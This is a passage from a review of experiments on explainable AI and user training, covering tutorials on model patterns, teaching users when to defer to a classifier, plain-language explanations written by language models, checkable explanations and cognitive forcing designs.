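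Lai and colleagues tried two ways of teaching the patterns. The first was a list of six guidelines taken from scientific papers. According to the guidelines, fake reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, and contain more verbs and superlatives. Genuine reviews use more concrete language, especially about space, such as "small" or "bathroom". Participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on the list.

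The other was a tutorial with ten example reviews. For each one:

1. The participant read the review and judged whether it was genuine.
2. The software revealed the correct answer and the model's prediction.
3. It also highlighted the ten words that mattered most to the model, in red for signs of a fake and green for signs of a genuine review, with darker colours for stronger signs.
4. The participant could move on after ten seconds.

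Lai and colleagues chose the examples in three ways: at random, to cover as many important words as possible, or to repeat important words at intervals, because spaced repetition helps people remember. A fifth group read the guidelines before and after working through the spaced examples.

In the first experiment, 480 people judged 20 new reviews each without help from the model. All five trained groups scored about 60%, better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and the random examples. No tutorial was significantly better than another. Only two participants beat the model on their own set of reviews. Yet 74% of the trained participants called their tutorial useful, including 90% of those who had both guidelines and examples.

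Interviews with 16 engineering students suggest that the tutorials achieved so little because students learned which words the model used but had to invent their own reasons for them. All 12 students who had seen examples were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a fake or a genuine review, and seven memorised words or matched patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

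### Training combined with live explanations

In the second experiment, all 480 participants had the guidelines and the spaced examples, then received different amounts of live help while judging new reviews. Those without help again scored about 60%, while those who saw red and green highlights scored above 70%. Single-colour highlights, which showed the important words but not what they indicated, brought no significant benefit. This agrees with the Singapore studies described earlier, in which signed bars helped people more than unsigned ones.

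People who had the red and green highlights did not perform significantly better when they were also given the model's prediction, the guidelines or a statement of the model's accuracy. Of the 320 people who had these highlights, 26 (8.1%) beat the model, but some were probably lucky because each had only 20 reviews. Most people who could see the prediction would have done better by always accepting it.

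Everyone in the second experiment had the tutorial, so it measured the effect of live help but not of training. The third experiment tested training directly with another 480 people. Half worked through the spaced examples, half had no tutorial, and everyone saw highlights while judging new reviews. Training improved accuracy (*p* < 0.001). The published effect size corresponds to about half a standard deviation, several times the average benefit of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis.

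This is the best evidence in these experiments that a short, model-specific lesson improves decisions made with an explanation. It doesn't show that the lesson made the explanation more useful, because nobody judged the new reviews without highlights. The tutorials also taught people about fake reviews in general, which in the first experiment helped somewhat even without highlights. Participants in the third experiment did not see the model's predictions for the new reviews, so the results can't show whether they became better at rejecting wrong predictions.

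The tutorials were poorly suited to teaching that skill. The model happened to be right about every example review, so participants never saw what its mistakes looked like.

### Why the simpler model was easier to learn from

People in the third experiment saw highlights from one of three sources: the linear model, BERT explained with LIME, or BERT's "attention", internal weights that indicate how much the model draws on each word. Those who saw the linear model's highlights were the most accurate and those who saw attention the least, although BERT was the better classifier. The linear model's group was also the most likely to find its tutorial useful (85%).

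Lai and colleagues conclude that simple models make better tutorials and explanations. But people did better with the linear model's highlights even without a tutorial, so at least part of its advantage came from the highlights themselves. The attention highlights also used only one colour, which had already proved unhelpful in the second experiment. The comparison with LIME is fairer because both LIME's and the linear model's highlights used red and green. The remaining difference may be because the linear model gives a word the same weight in every review, so a lesson from one review applies to the next, whereas in BERT a word's influence depends on its context.

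Even a linear model can be hard to teach if its clues overlap. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, study models that look for patterns of words instead of single words. Their example is a model that judges whether the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant" is positive:

| Pattern found in the sentence | Contribution |
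|---|---|
| A positive word ("better") | +1.2 |
| "hot sausages" | +0.5 |
| "nothing" | −0.4 |
| "nothing" followed closely by a positive word | −0.9 |
| Constant | −0.1 |
| Total | +0.3 |

The model converts the total into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.3), or 57%, that the sentence is positive. An ordinary explanation would rank "better" first. But the pattern "nothing" plus a positive word cancels three-quarters of that word's contribution, so Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni argue that the model answers "positive" because of "hot sausages". Their method, AXPLR, treats patterns as arguments that support or attack one another, and builds the explanation from them.

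A tutorial that taught each clue separately would leave this out. A user who had learned that "better" is a strong positive sign would expect the model to be confident. Without the two patterns involving "nothing", the model would be confident, with a probability of 83%.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Instead of teaching how a model reaches its answers, a tutorial can teach when to use them. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, start from a simple rule for each case:

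use the AI's answer if the person's expected error ≥ the AI's expected error

Their method assumes that people who learn this lesson from one example will apply it to similar cases and follow their old habits elsewhere. It then picks teaching examples one at a time, always adding the one that should prevent the most mistakes.

They tested the method on questions about Wikipedia passages, with a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. A session lasted about 20 minutes and included nine teaching examples, each from a different topic. Participants first answered the question themselves or left it to the AI. They then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether they should have left it to the AI. Next, they saw two contrasting examples and a list of typical words, which showed which questions the lesson applied to. Finally, participants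 wrote the lesson in their own words and could consult these notes during the test.

In the test, they answered 15 new questions without feedback. They could leave a question to the AI but could not see its answer first. An untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. A third group had a tutorial based on LIME, without the contrasting examples or the lists of words. Each group had 50 people. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely an answer's words match the correct answer.

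| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained with the new method | 58.2 |
| – the 25 who wrote the right lessons | 62.8 |
| – the 25 who did not | 53.5 |
| Trained with LIME | 52.9 |
| No training, but able to see the AI's answers | 57.6 |

Training gave no overall advantage over seeing the AI's answers. This is a demanding comparison, because users can notice from an AI's answer that something is wrong. Including an untrained group that did not see the answers would have isolated the effect of the training.

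Half the trained participants worked out that the AI was good or bad at particular topics. The others wrote lessons that were irrelevant, too narrow or too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when it was good only at musicians. With LIME, only 14 of 50 wrote the right lessons. Among participants trained with the new method, those who wrote the right lessons scored nine points higher than the rest (*p* = 0.01), but this may be because they were more careful. Even participants who wrote the right lessons often didn't follow them and left questions to the AI on topics where it was always wrong.

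Real models' failures rarely divide so clearly by topic, and half the participants had missed even this simple pattern. In a follow-up, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore automated the search for patterns instead of leaving it to people. An algorithm finds groups of cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group in words. To refine a description, the program looks for cases outside the group that fit it and cases inside the group that don't. In one illustration, the program changed "The highway during the night" to describe an uncongested highway at night, because the first version didn't mention that there were no other cars.

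Participants tried to detect traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. They first read a card that described the AI's training data and goal and gave average accuracy for the AI (78%) and for people (72%). The card also showed that the AI was 90% accurate on images with more than five traffic lights but only 62% accurate on images with one to four. In each lesson, participants judged an image with the AI's help, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then saw a description of the wider group of images it belonged to, with advice on whether to rely on the AI for that group and more examples to browse. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

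This onboarding improved the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2% compared with no onboarding, a statistically significant gain. The AI's explanation was a box drawn around any traffic light it detected. As in the third hotel-review experiment, training helped people who could see an explanation, but nobody tested whether it would have helped as much without one.

The same method had no effect on a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was right 69% of the time and gave a one-sentence explanation. This is surprising, because Mozannar and colleagues had deliberately created a pattern to teach by including five subjects in which the model was much better than average and five in which it was much worse. When they skipped the onboarding and only displayed advice on when to rely on the model, people did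 worse than without the advice.

### Correcting people's view of their own ability

Even a user who knows how often a model is right must decide whether their own answer is likely to be better. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested a tutorial meant to correct people's view of their own ability. The 249 participants answered six difficult multiple-choice logic questions, estimated how many they had got right, went through the tutorial and answered six more. They answered each question first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time.

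The tutorial consisted of four more questions, and the AI was right about two of them. After each question, participants learned the correct answer, and those who had been wrong read an explanation of their mistake. A comparison group answered the same four questions without feedback.

People who overrated themselves in the first round often ignored good advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who had judged themselves correctly. The table shows how accuracy changed among those who took the tutorial.

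| First-round self-estimate | Participants | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 50 | 46% | 51% |
| Too low | 37 | 73% | 55% |

The improvement among people who had overrated themselves was not significant (*p* = 0.075), but the decline among those who had underrated themselves was (*p* < 0.001). He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made some of these people overconfident, or that seeing the AI make mistakes put them off using it.

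Chance is a simpler explanation for much of the decline, as it was for some of the HR managers' gain. People in this experiment answered 57% of questions correctly on average. If each person had a 57% chance of getting each question right, scores on six questions would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points (√(0.57 × 0.43 / 6) ≈ 0.20). People who were lucky before the tutorial would often have scored higher than they thought, and so been classed as underrating themselves. Their scores would then fall back towards 57% with or without a tutorial, and they fell to 55%. To tell whether the tutorial helped or harmed either group, He and colleagues would need to compare these changes with those of similar people who had no tutorial.

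Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy in the second round (*p* = 0.12). Like the mushroom experiment, this one had a 2 × 2 design, crossing the tutorial with an explanation that highlighted the phrases that most influenced the AI. The explanation had no significant effect either, and there was no sign of an interaction (*p* = 0.82). But with about 62 people per group, the experiment could reliably have detected only an interaction of about 15 percentage points or more. And the tutorial taught people about logic questions and their own mistakes, not how to read the highlights.

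The benefit of training may still depend on how good people already are at the task. In a 2022 experiment by Chiang and Yin, cited by He and colleagues, lessons on machine learning reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task but made no difference to the others.

### Debugging the system first

*To Err Is AI!*, the debugging experiment from the previous section, also used hotel reviews. Kulesza and colleagues had given some reason for optimism about debugging in 2015, when they found that debugging a system with the help of explanations improved people's understanding of it.

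Participants judged ten reviews, did eight debugging exercises, and then judged ten more. In each exercise, they saw a review with the AI's prediction and LIME highlights. They corrected any highlights that seemed wrong and said whether the prediction was right. Afterwards, they learned which corrections they had missed and whether the AI had been right. Another group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

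| Measure among people who did the exercises | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched from a wrong first answer to right advice | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice | 64% | 61% |

People became less willing to take good advice and no better at resisting bad advice. The drop was largest among those who saw the AI's worst mistakes first, whose rate of switching to correct advice fell from 43% to 29%. However, the changes did not differ significantly among the groups, including the one without debugging. Tiredness may explain part of the decline, since the sessions averaged 51 minutes instead of the planned 30.

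The exercises also made the AI look less accurate than it was. It was wrong in four of the eight exercises, but in only two of every ten ordinary reviews. Anyone who took the exercises as typical would have thought it was right half the time. Participants had underestimated the AI from the start, guessing that it was right about six times in ten, and the exercises did not correct this.

The feedback on highlights was also based partly on the guidelines for spotting fake reviews, not just on the model. The researchers had adjusted the AI's highlights by hand to fit those guidelines, and participants had to reproduce the adjustments. For example, the AI had marked "hotel" as a sign of a fake, and participants learned from the feedback that it should be neutral. They learned where the highlights departed from the guidelines, but not when those departures made the prediction wrong.

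### Content, practice and transfer

The five experiments or series of experiments used similar methods but taught different things.

| Training | Content | Practice and feedback | Length | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, example-based tutorials | Words the model associates with fake reviews | Judge a review, then see the answer and highlights | 10 examples | New reviews of the same hotels |
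| Mozannar and colleagues, Wikipedia questions | Topics on which the AI is right or wrong | Answer, get feedback, write a rule | 9 examples in a 20-minute session | Nine taught topics and two untaught ones |
| Mozannar and colleagues, traffic lights | Accuracy by type of image, and when to rely on the AI | Judge an image, get feedback, read a rule, repeat missed lessons | One lesson per group of images | New images from the same collection |
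| He and colleagues | The user's own mistakes | Answer, then read why the answer was wrong | 4 questions | New logic questions |
| *To Err Is AI!* | Faults in predictions and highlights | Correct highlights, then get feedback | 8 exercises | New reviews from the same collection |

All five included practice with feedback, so that cannot be enough on its own. The clearest gains came from the hotel-review and traffic-light tutorials, which taught patterns that people could recognise in a new case, such as a word or a type of image. The tutorial on logic questions and the debugging exercises mainly showed people that they or the AI could be wrong, without helping them predict when. The tasks and models also differed, and the results for multiple-choice questions answered with GPT-3.5 show that a teachable pattern doesn't guarantee a benefit.

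None of the training required prior data-science knowledge, and the people who gained from it were ordinary online workers. Users can therefore learn something useful about one model without first taking a general data-science course. The experiments don't show whether people who knew more data science would have learned more, or whether an equally long general lesson would have worked just as well.

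There is little evidence on whether training helps with topics it didn't cover. In the Wikipedia experiment, trained participants scored 56.8 on the topics they had studied, and untrained participants scored 56.0. On the two topics left out of the training, the trained group scored 70.9 and the untrained group 72.9. The questions on those two topics were evidently easier. The scores are uncertain by more than ten points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

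None of these researchers replaced the model after the training, although organisations regularly replace theirs. A list of the subjects in which GPT-3.5 was weak would be of little use to someone working with a current model. Updating the lessons for a model with different weaknesses would require at least a new analysis of its errors, and probably new records of how people used it. Before creating the traffic-light onboarding, Mozannar and colleagues had 25 people judge images with and without the AI to find out where they relied on it too much or too little.

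## Whether better explanations can replace user training

Employers who train staff on a particular model have to rewrite the lesson whenever they replace the model, and teach it to every new employee. Improving the explanation helps all its users at once. If explanations can be clear enough for anyone to use, organisations may not need to teach staff data science or the weaknesses of a particular model.

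### Why the explanation may be at fault

Untrained people made better decisions when the AI's explanations were pictures of similar mushrooms or heatmaps of circuit boards. By contrast, most of the machine-learning practitioners whom Kaur and colleagues surveyed could not say what the scores in a chart represented. A short course is unlikely to teach users to read a chart that people with years of experience can't. Users may need data-science knowledge only because engineers designed the charts for other engineers.

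A direct test would compare untrained people who see an improved explanation with trained people who see the old one. Researchers have mostly asked the easier question of whether people do better with an improved explanation than with the usual one or none. Even a clear improvement would not show whether training adds a further benefit.

### Translating charts into plain language

*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a software package that sends SHAP values and charts to ChatGPT and asks for a plain-language explanation. Developers can add what each input means, what the model is for, and whether the reader is a layperson or an expert. Five laypeople and two doctors rated the explanations for a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. The table shows their average ratings for understandability, from 1 to 5.

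| Explanation | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP charts alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Charts with text from a simple prompt | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Charts with text from ContextualSHAP | 3.28 | 4.20 |

Nobody tested whether the seven participants had understood the explanations. ChatGPT's text can also introduce errors. In early trials, ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the patient. For the loan applicant in the earlier example, that would mean reporting a risk of 20% instead of 47%. Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions to the prompt to prevent this. One of their published examples links a high enzyme level to possible alcohol use, although the model had no information about drinking. The remark is medically reasonable, but a layperson can't tell which parts of the text describe the model and which come from ChatGPT's general knowledge of medicine.

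*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a much larger test. Its 128 participants saw seven explanations from published research, including SHAP and LIME charts, once alone and once with text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used explanation tools gained most, as we would expect if the text made up for missing knowledge. However, 59% said they used such tools at least weekly, so either the sample was unusual or many people misunderstood the question.

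Truss and colleagues did not measure comprehension or reliance, and they acknowledge that logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding. Some of the text also gave people reasons for trust that had little to do with the chart. For example, participants read beside the circuit-board heatmap how much such heatmaps had helped the factory workers in the experiment by Senoner and colleagues. Perceived understanding rose most for this item, by 0.53 points.

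People's sense of understanding can be a very poor guide to how well they actually understand an AI system. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), 149 people checked an AI's labels for abusive online comments using LIME explanations. They then rated their own understanding and took a 12-question test on the system. The correlation between their ratings and test scores was 0.01.

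*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 hospital nurses and ward managers could read a chart that came with a plain-language note. The chart showed a forecast of how much care patients would need, with a line for the most likely value and a shaded band for the range of other plausible values. The note explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. Participants scored an average of 0.94 at identifying the days that needed more or fewer staff, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing days. They scored only 0.38 at finding the days with the least uncertainty. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width.

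Everyone who saw the band had access to the note, so the study can't show how much the note helped, but the note didn't solve the problem. Even participants who broadly understood the band weren't always sure how to use it, and one asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?"

### Written explanations and wrong advice

Text can also be easy to understand and still lead to worse decisions. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students judge 80 chest X-rays each. For every X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. A quarter of the cases came with no explanation, a quarter with a saliency map, a quarter with a written explanation and a quarter with both. A model trained on radiologists' reports wrote the text explanations, which described features such as the location and size of an abnormality.

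Participants liked the written explanations best and the saliency maps least. They also thought the AI with saliency maps was less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. Across all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only saliency maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both.

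The text seems mainly to persuade users, like the explanation in the pneumonia example, so its overall effect depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose text and saliency maps led to the same overall accuracy in this study. The 6.2 points lost with text on wrong advice would then be offset by a gain of about 2.7 points on right advice (0.3 × 6.2 / 0.7). If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, their overall accuracy would be about 1.8 points higher with text than with saliency maps, even though text made them worse at catching errors.

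More accurate explanations would not necessarily help. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, regardless of whether the AI's conclusion was right. For instance, an explanation might correctly describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was relatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation.

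Explanations helped when good ones came with correct advice and poor ones with wrong advice. In those cases, people with both text and saliency maps were 7.1 points more accurate than people with text alone and 4.5 points more accurate than people with maps alone. But developers can't arrange this pairing without knowing in advance which advice is wrong.

### Changing the format to suit the user

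Designers can also change what an explanation contains. An ordinary counterfactual might be that a model would have valued a house at €50,000 less if the house had 95 square metres of living space instead of 120. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres, so the user should learn more about how the model behaves.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and interval counterfactuals with SHAP scores and with no explanation, using 236 online workers and Dutch house-price data. Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses after seeing the AI's estimate. Those shown interval counterfactuals made errors about 0.16 standard deviations smaller than those given no explanation. The gains from ordinary counterfactuals (0.12) and SHAP scores (0.10) were not significant.

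Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, although they call interval counterfactuals clearly superior. The gap between interval and ordinary counterfactuals is only 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. No explanation made people significantly better at predicting the AI's estimates for another 20 houses. Adjusting for participants' self-rated knowledge of AI left the benefit of intervals almost unchanged, but that adjustment can't show whether more knowledgeable people benefited more from them.

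In the last part of the experiment, participants chose between making their own estimate and leaving it to the AI. When they had full information about the house, people in the interval group left it to the AI significantly more often than people who had never seen explanations. This was mostly sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own, but their choices don't show that they could tell when the AI was wrong.

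Asking users which explanation they prefer is another way to choose a format. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten Italian clinicians each reviewed ten COVID-19 patients whom a model had assigned to hospital or home care. They saw three explanations for every patient: SHAP scores, a small decision tree, and a diagram of the probable links between the patient's characteristics. SHAP was the most popular overall, though infectious-disease specialists chose it more often (72% of cases) than emergency doctors did (44%). One emergency doctor liked the decision trees because they resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors follow.

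The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half of the predictions were wrong. Even if they accepted every right prediction, they must also have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. They had all watched a video on how to read the explanations, so a little training plus a popular format was not enough to prevent this. The three clinicians who said they were familiar with AI agreed less often (70% to 80%), but they must still have accepted at least 40% of the wrong predictions.

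The clinicians never saw predictions without explanations, so these figures don't show that the explanations caused the over-reliance. The wrong predictions were also hard to spot. Bergomi and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, and many of these patients were probably borderline cases.

If people need different explanations, software could adapt them to each user. Nimmo and colleagues tested whether users' characteristics could guide this. Age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in scores on the study's test of understanding. Predicting a person's score from all of these would reduce the typical error by about 5% (1 − √0.90 ≈ 0.05). Age and openness to new ideas were the only significant predictors, and people who were older or more open scored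 slightly lower.

Experience with AI did not predict understanding, but nearly everyone rated their experience between 1 and 4 on a scale that went up to 10, so the study can't show whether experts would have understood the explanations better. It does suggest that there is little point in tailoring explanations to users' personalities. Tailoring them to users' jobs seems more promising, given the emergency doctor's comment, but neither study tested whether this improves decisions.

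### Explanations that users can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only if it lets the person verify the AI's answer. The paper also argues that researchers have been trying to improve the wrong aspect of explanations, which don't have to reveal how the AI reached its answer.

Suppose an AI draws a route through a maze. Finding a route may take several minutes, but checking one takes a few seconds. If the line runs from entrance to exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right. The user needs to understand how mazes work, but doesn't need to know anything about data or models. If the line crosses a wall, that route fails, but there may be another that the user would have to find. If the AI says that no route exists, it has no route to draw, so the user can't check the answer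 this way.

A quotation can work the same way. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a reliable encyclopedia, the user only has to read that sentence to check the answer.

When people can check answers perfectly, even a poor AI is useful. Suppose a task has many possible answers, the AI is right with probability *p*, and a person working alone is right with probability *h*. The person accepts every right answer and solves the remaining cases unaided, so:

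joint accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)*h*

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time still raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%.

An attribution usually doesn't allow this kind of check. Fok and Weld imagine a film review that praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film was terrible. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. Even if the highlights show exactly why the AI gave that label, and the user understands them perfectly, they don't show that the label is wrong. To find that out, the user has to read the whole review, which means doing the task without the AI's help.

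Even careful reading of an explanation may not show whether a prediction about the future is correct, since a loan applicant's chart looks the same whether or not the applicant later repays. An attribution can sometimes expose a serious fault, such as the model's reliance on the printed label in the X-ray example. But a model can be wrong for a believable reason or right for a bad one, so the user still has to judge the case independently.

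Fok and Weld compare their theory with 29 earlier results. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people did equally well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable when the results were already known, and the tasks also differed in other ways. The later gain from circuit-board heatmaps fits the theory, since workers could check the AI's answer by looking at the marked spot.

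Experiments that varied the effort of checking also support this. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about protecting people from manipulative chatbots, summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Fok and Weld suggested that a partial check might be enough, such as a drawing of 90% of the route through a maze. In another experiment described in *AI Watchdog*, people were less likely to accept wrong answers when given partial solutions than when given no explanation, but complete solutions worked better.

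If Fok and Weld are right, users do not need data-science literacy when they can easily check an answer, and it is of limited use when an explanation gives them no way to check. Without a way to check, users need to know how often the AI is right on similar cases, which an explanation of one case rarely shows. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often fails there. Model-specific training provides this kind of knowledge, so better explanations are least able to replace such training when answers are hardest to check.

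### What an unfaithful explanation leaves out

Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the user can check the answer with it. A route through a maze can be valid even if the AI didn't find it by the method it describes. But this argument works only when the user can check the answer. Users who have to judge the AI's reasons instead need to know that the AI actually relied on them.

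The written explanation in the earlier loan example mentioned debts and missed payments but not the postcode, which also counted. The loan officer could not work this out from the explanation, even with lending experience or a statistics degree. Training might prompt the officer to ask what was left out, but someone with access to the model would have to find the answer.

Translating a chart into text creates a second opportunity for such errors. Truss and colleagues point out that the chart has to represent the model faithfully, and the language model then has to represent the chart faithfully. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, the text is faithful in 81% of cases.

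Developers can test for some of these failures. Bergomi and colleagues checked whether their explanations led to the same answer as the model. SHAP did so for all 50 patients, but the decision trees did so for only 48, so two trees explained an answer the model hadn't given. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that an explanation gives the model's actual reasons, because different reasons can lead to the same answer.

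### Getting people to check

Even a clear, faithful and checkable explanation doesn't help people who ignore it, as most participants apparently did in the study by Spillner and colleagues. Making explanations more noticeable may not be enough. In the second part of the nurse-scheduling study, Rollwagen and colleagues gave the 16 participants two sets of six suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving a particular nurse a day off. One set came with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants wore eye-tracking glasses.

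| Measure | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted out of six (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |

The explanations led planners to look more at the advice and less at the schedule, where they could have checked it, but had no significant effect on how many suggestions they accepted. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations reassured planners, who then relied on them instead of checking, but the explanations may instead have helped planners find the relevant shifts faster. We can't tell from their results which interpretation is correct, because the researchers didn't classify the suggestions as right or wrong. Three participants hadn't noticed the explanations.

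Software can also make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first.

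These three designs, known as cognitive forcing functions, reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. All three included the AI's explanation, so the experiment doesn't establish whether people read it more carefully or did more of the task themselves.

Cognitive forcing is a direct alternative to some kinds of training. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which interventions at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching clinicians about common errors of judgement. But extra time doesn't supply missing knowledge. A ward manager who thinks the highest point of a shaded band marks the greatest uncertainty could study the band for 30 seconds and still think so.

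In the meal experiment, forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. *AI Watchdog* reports a later study in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.
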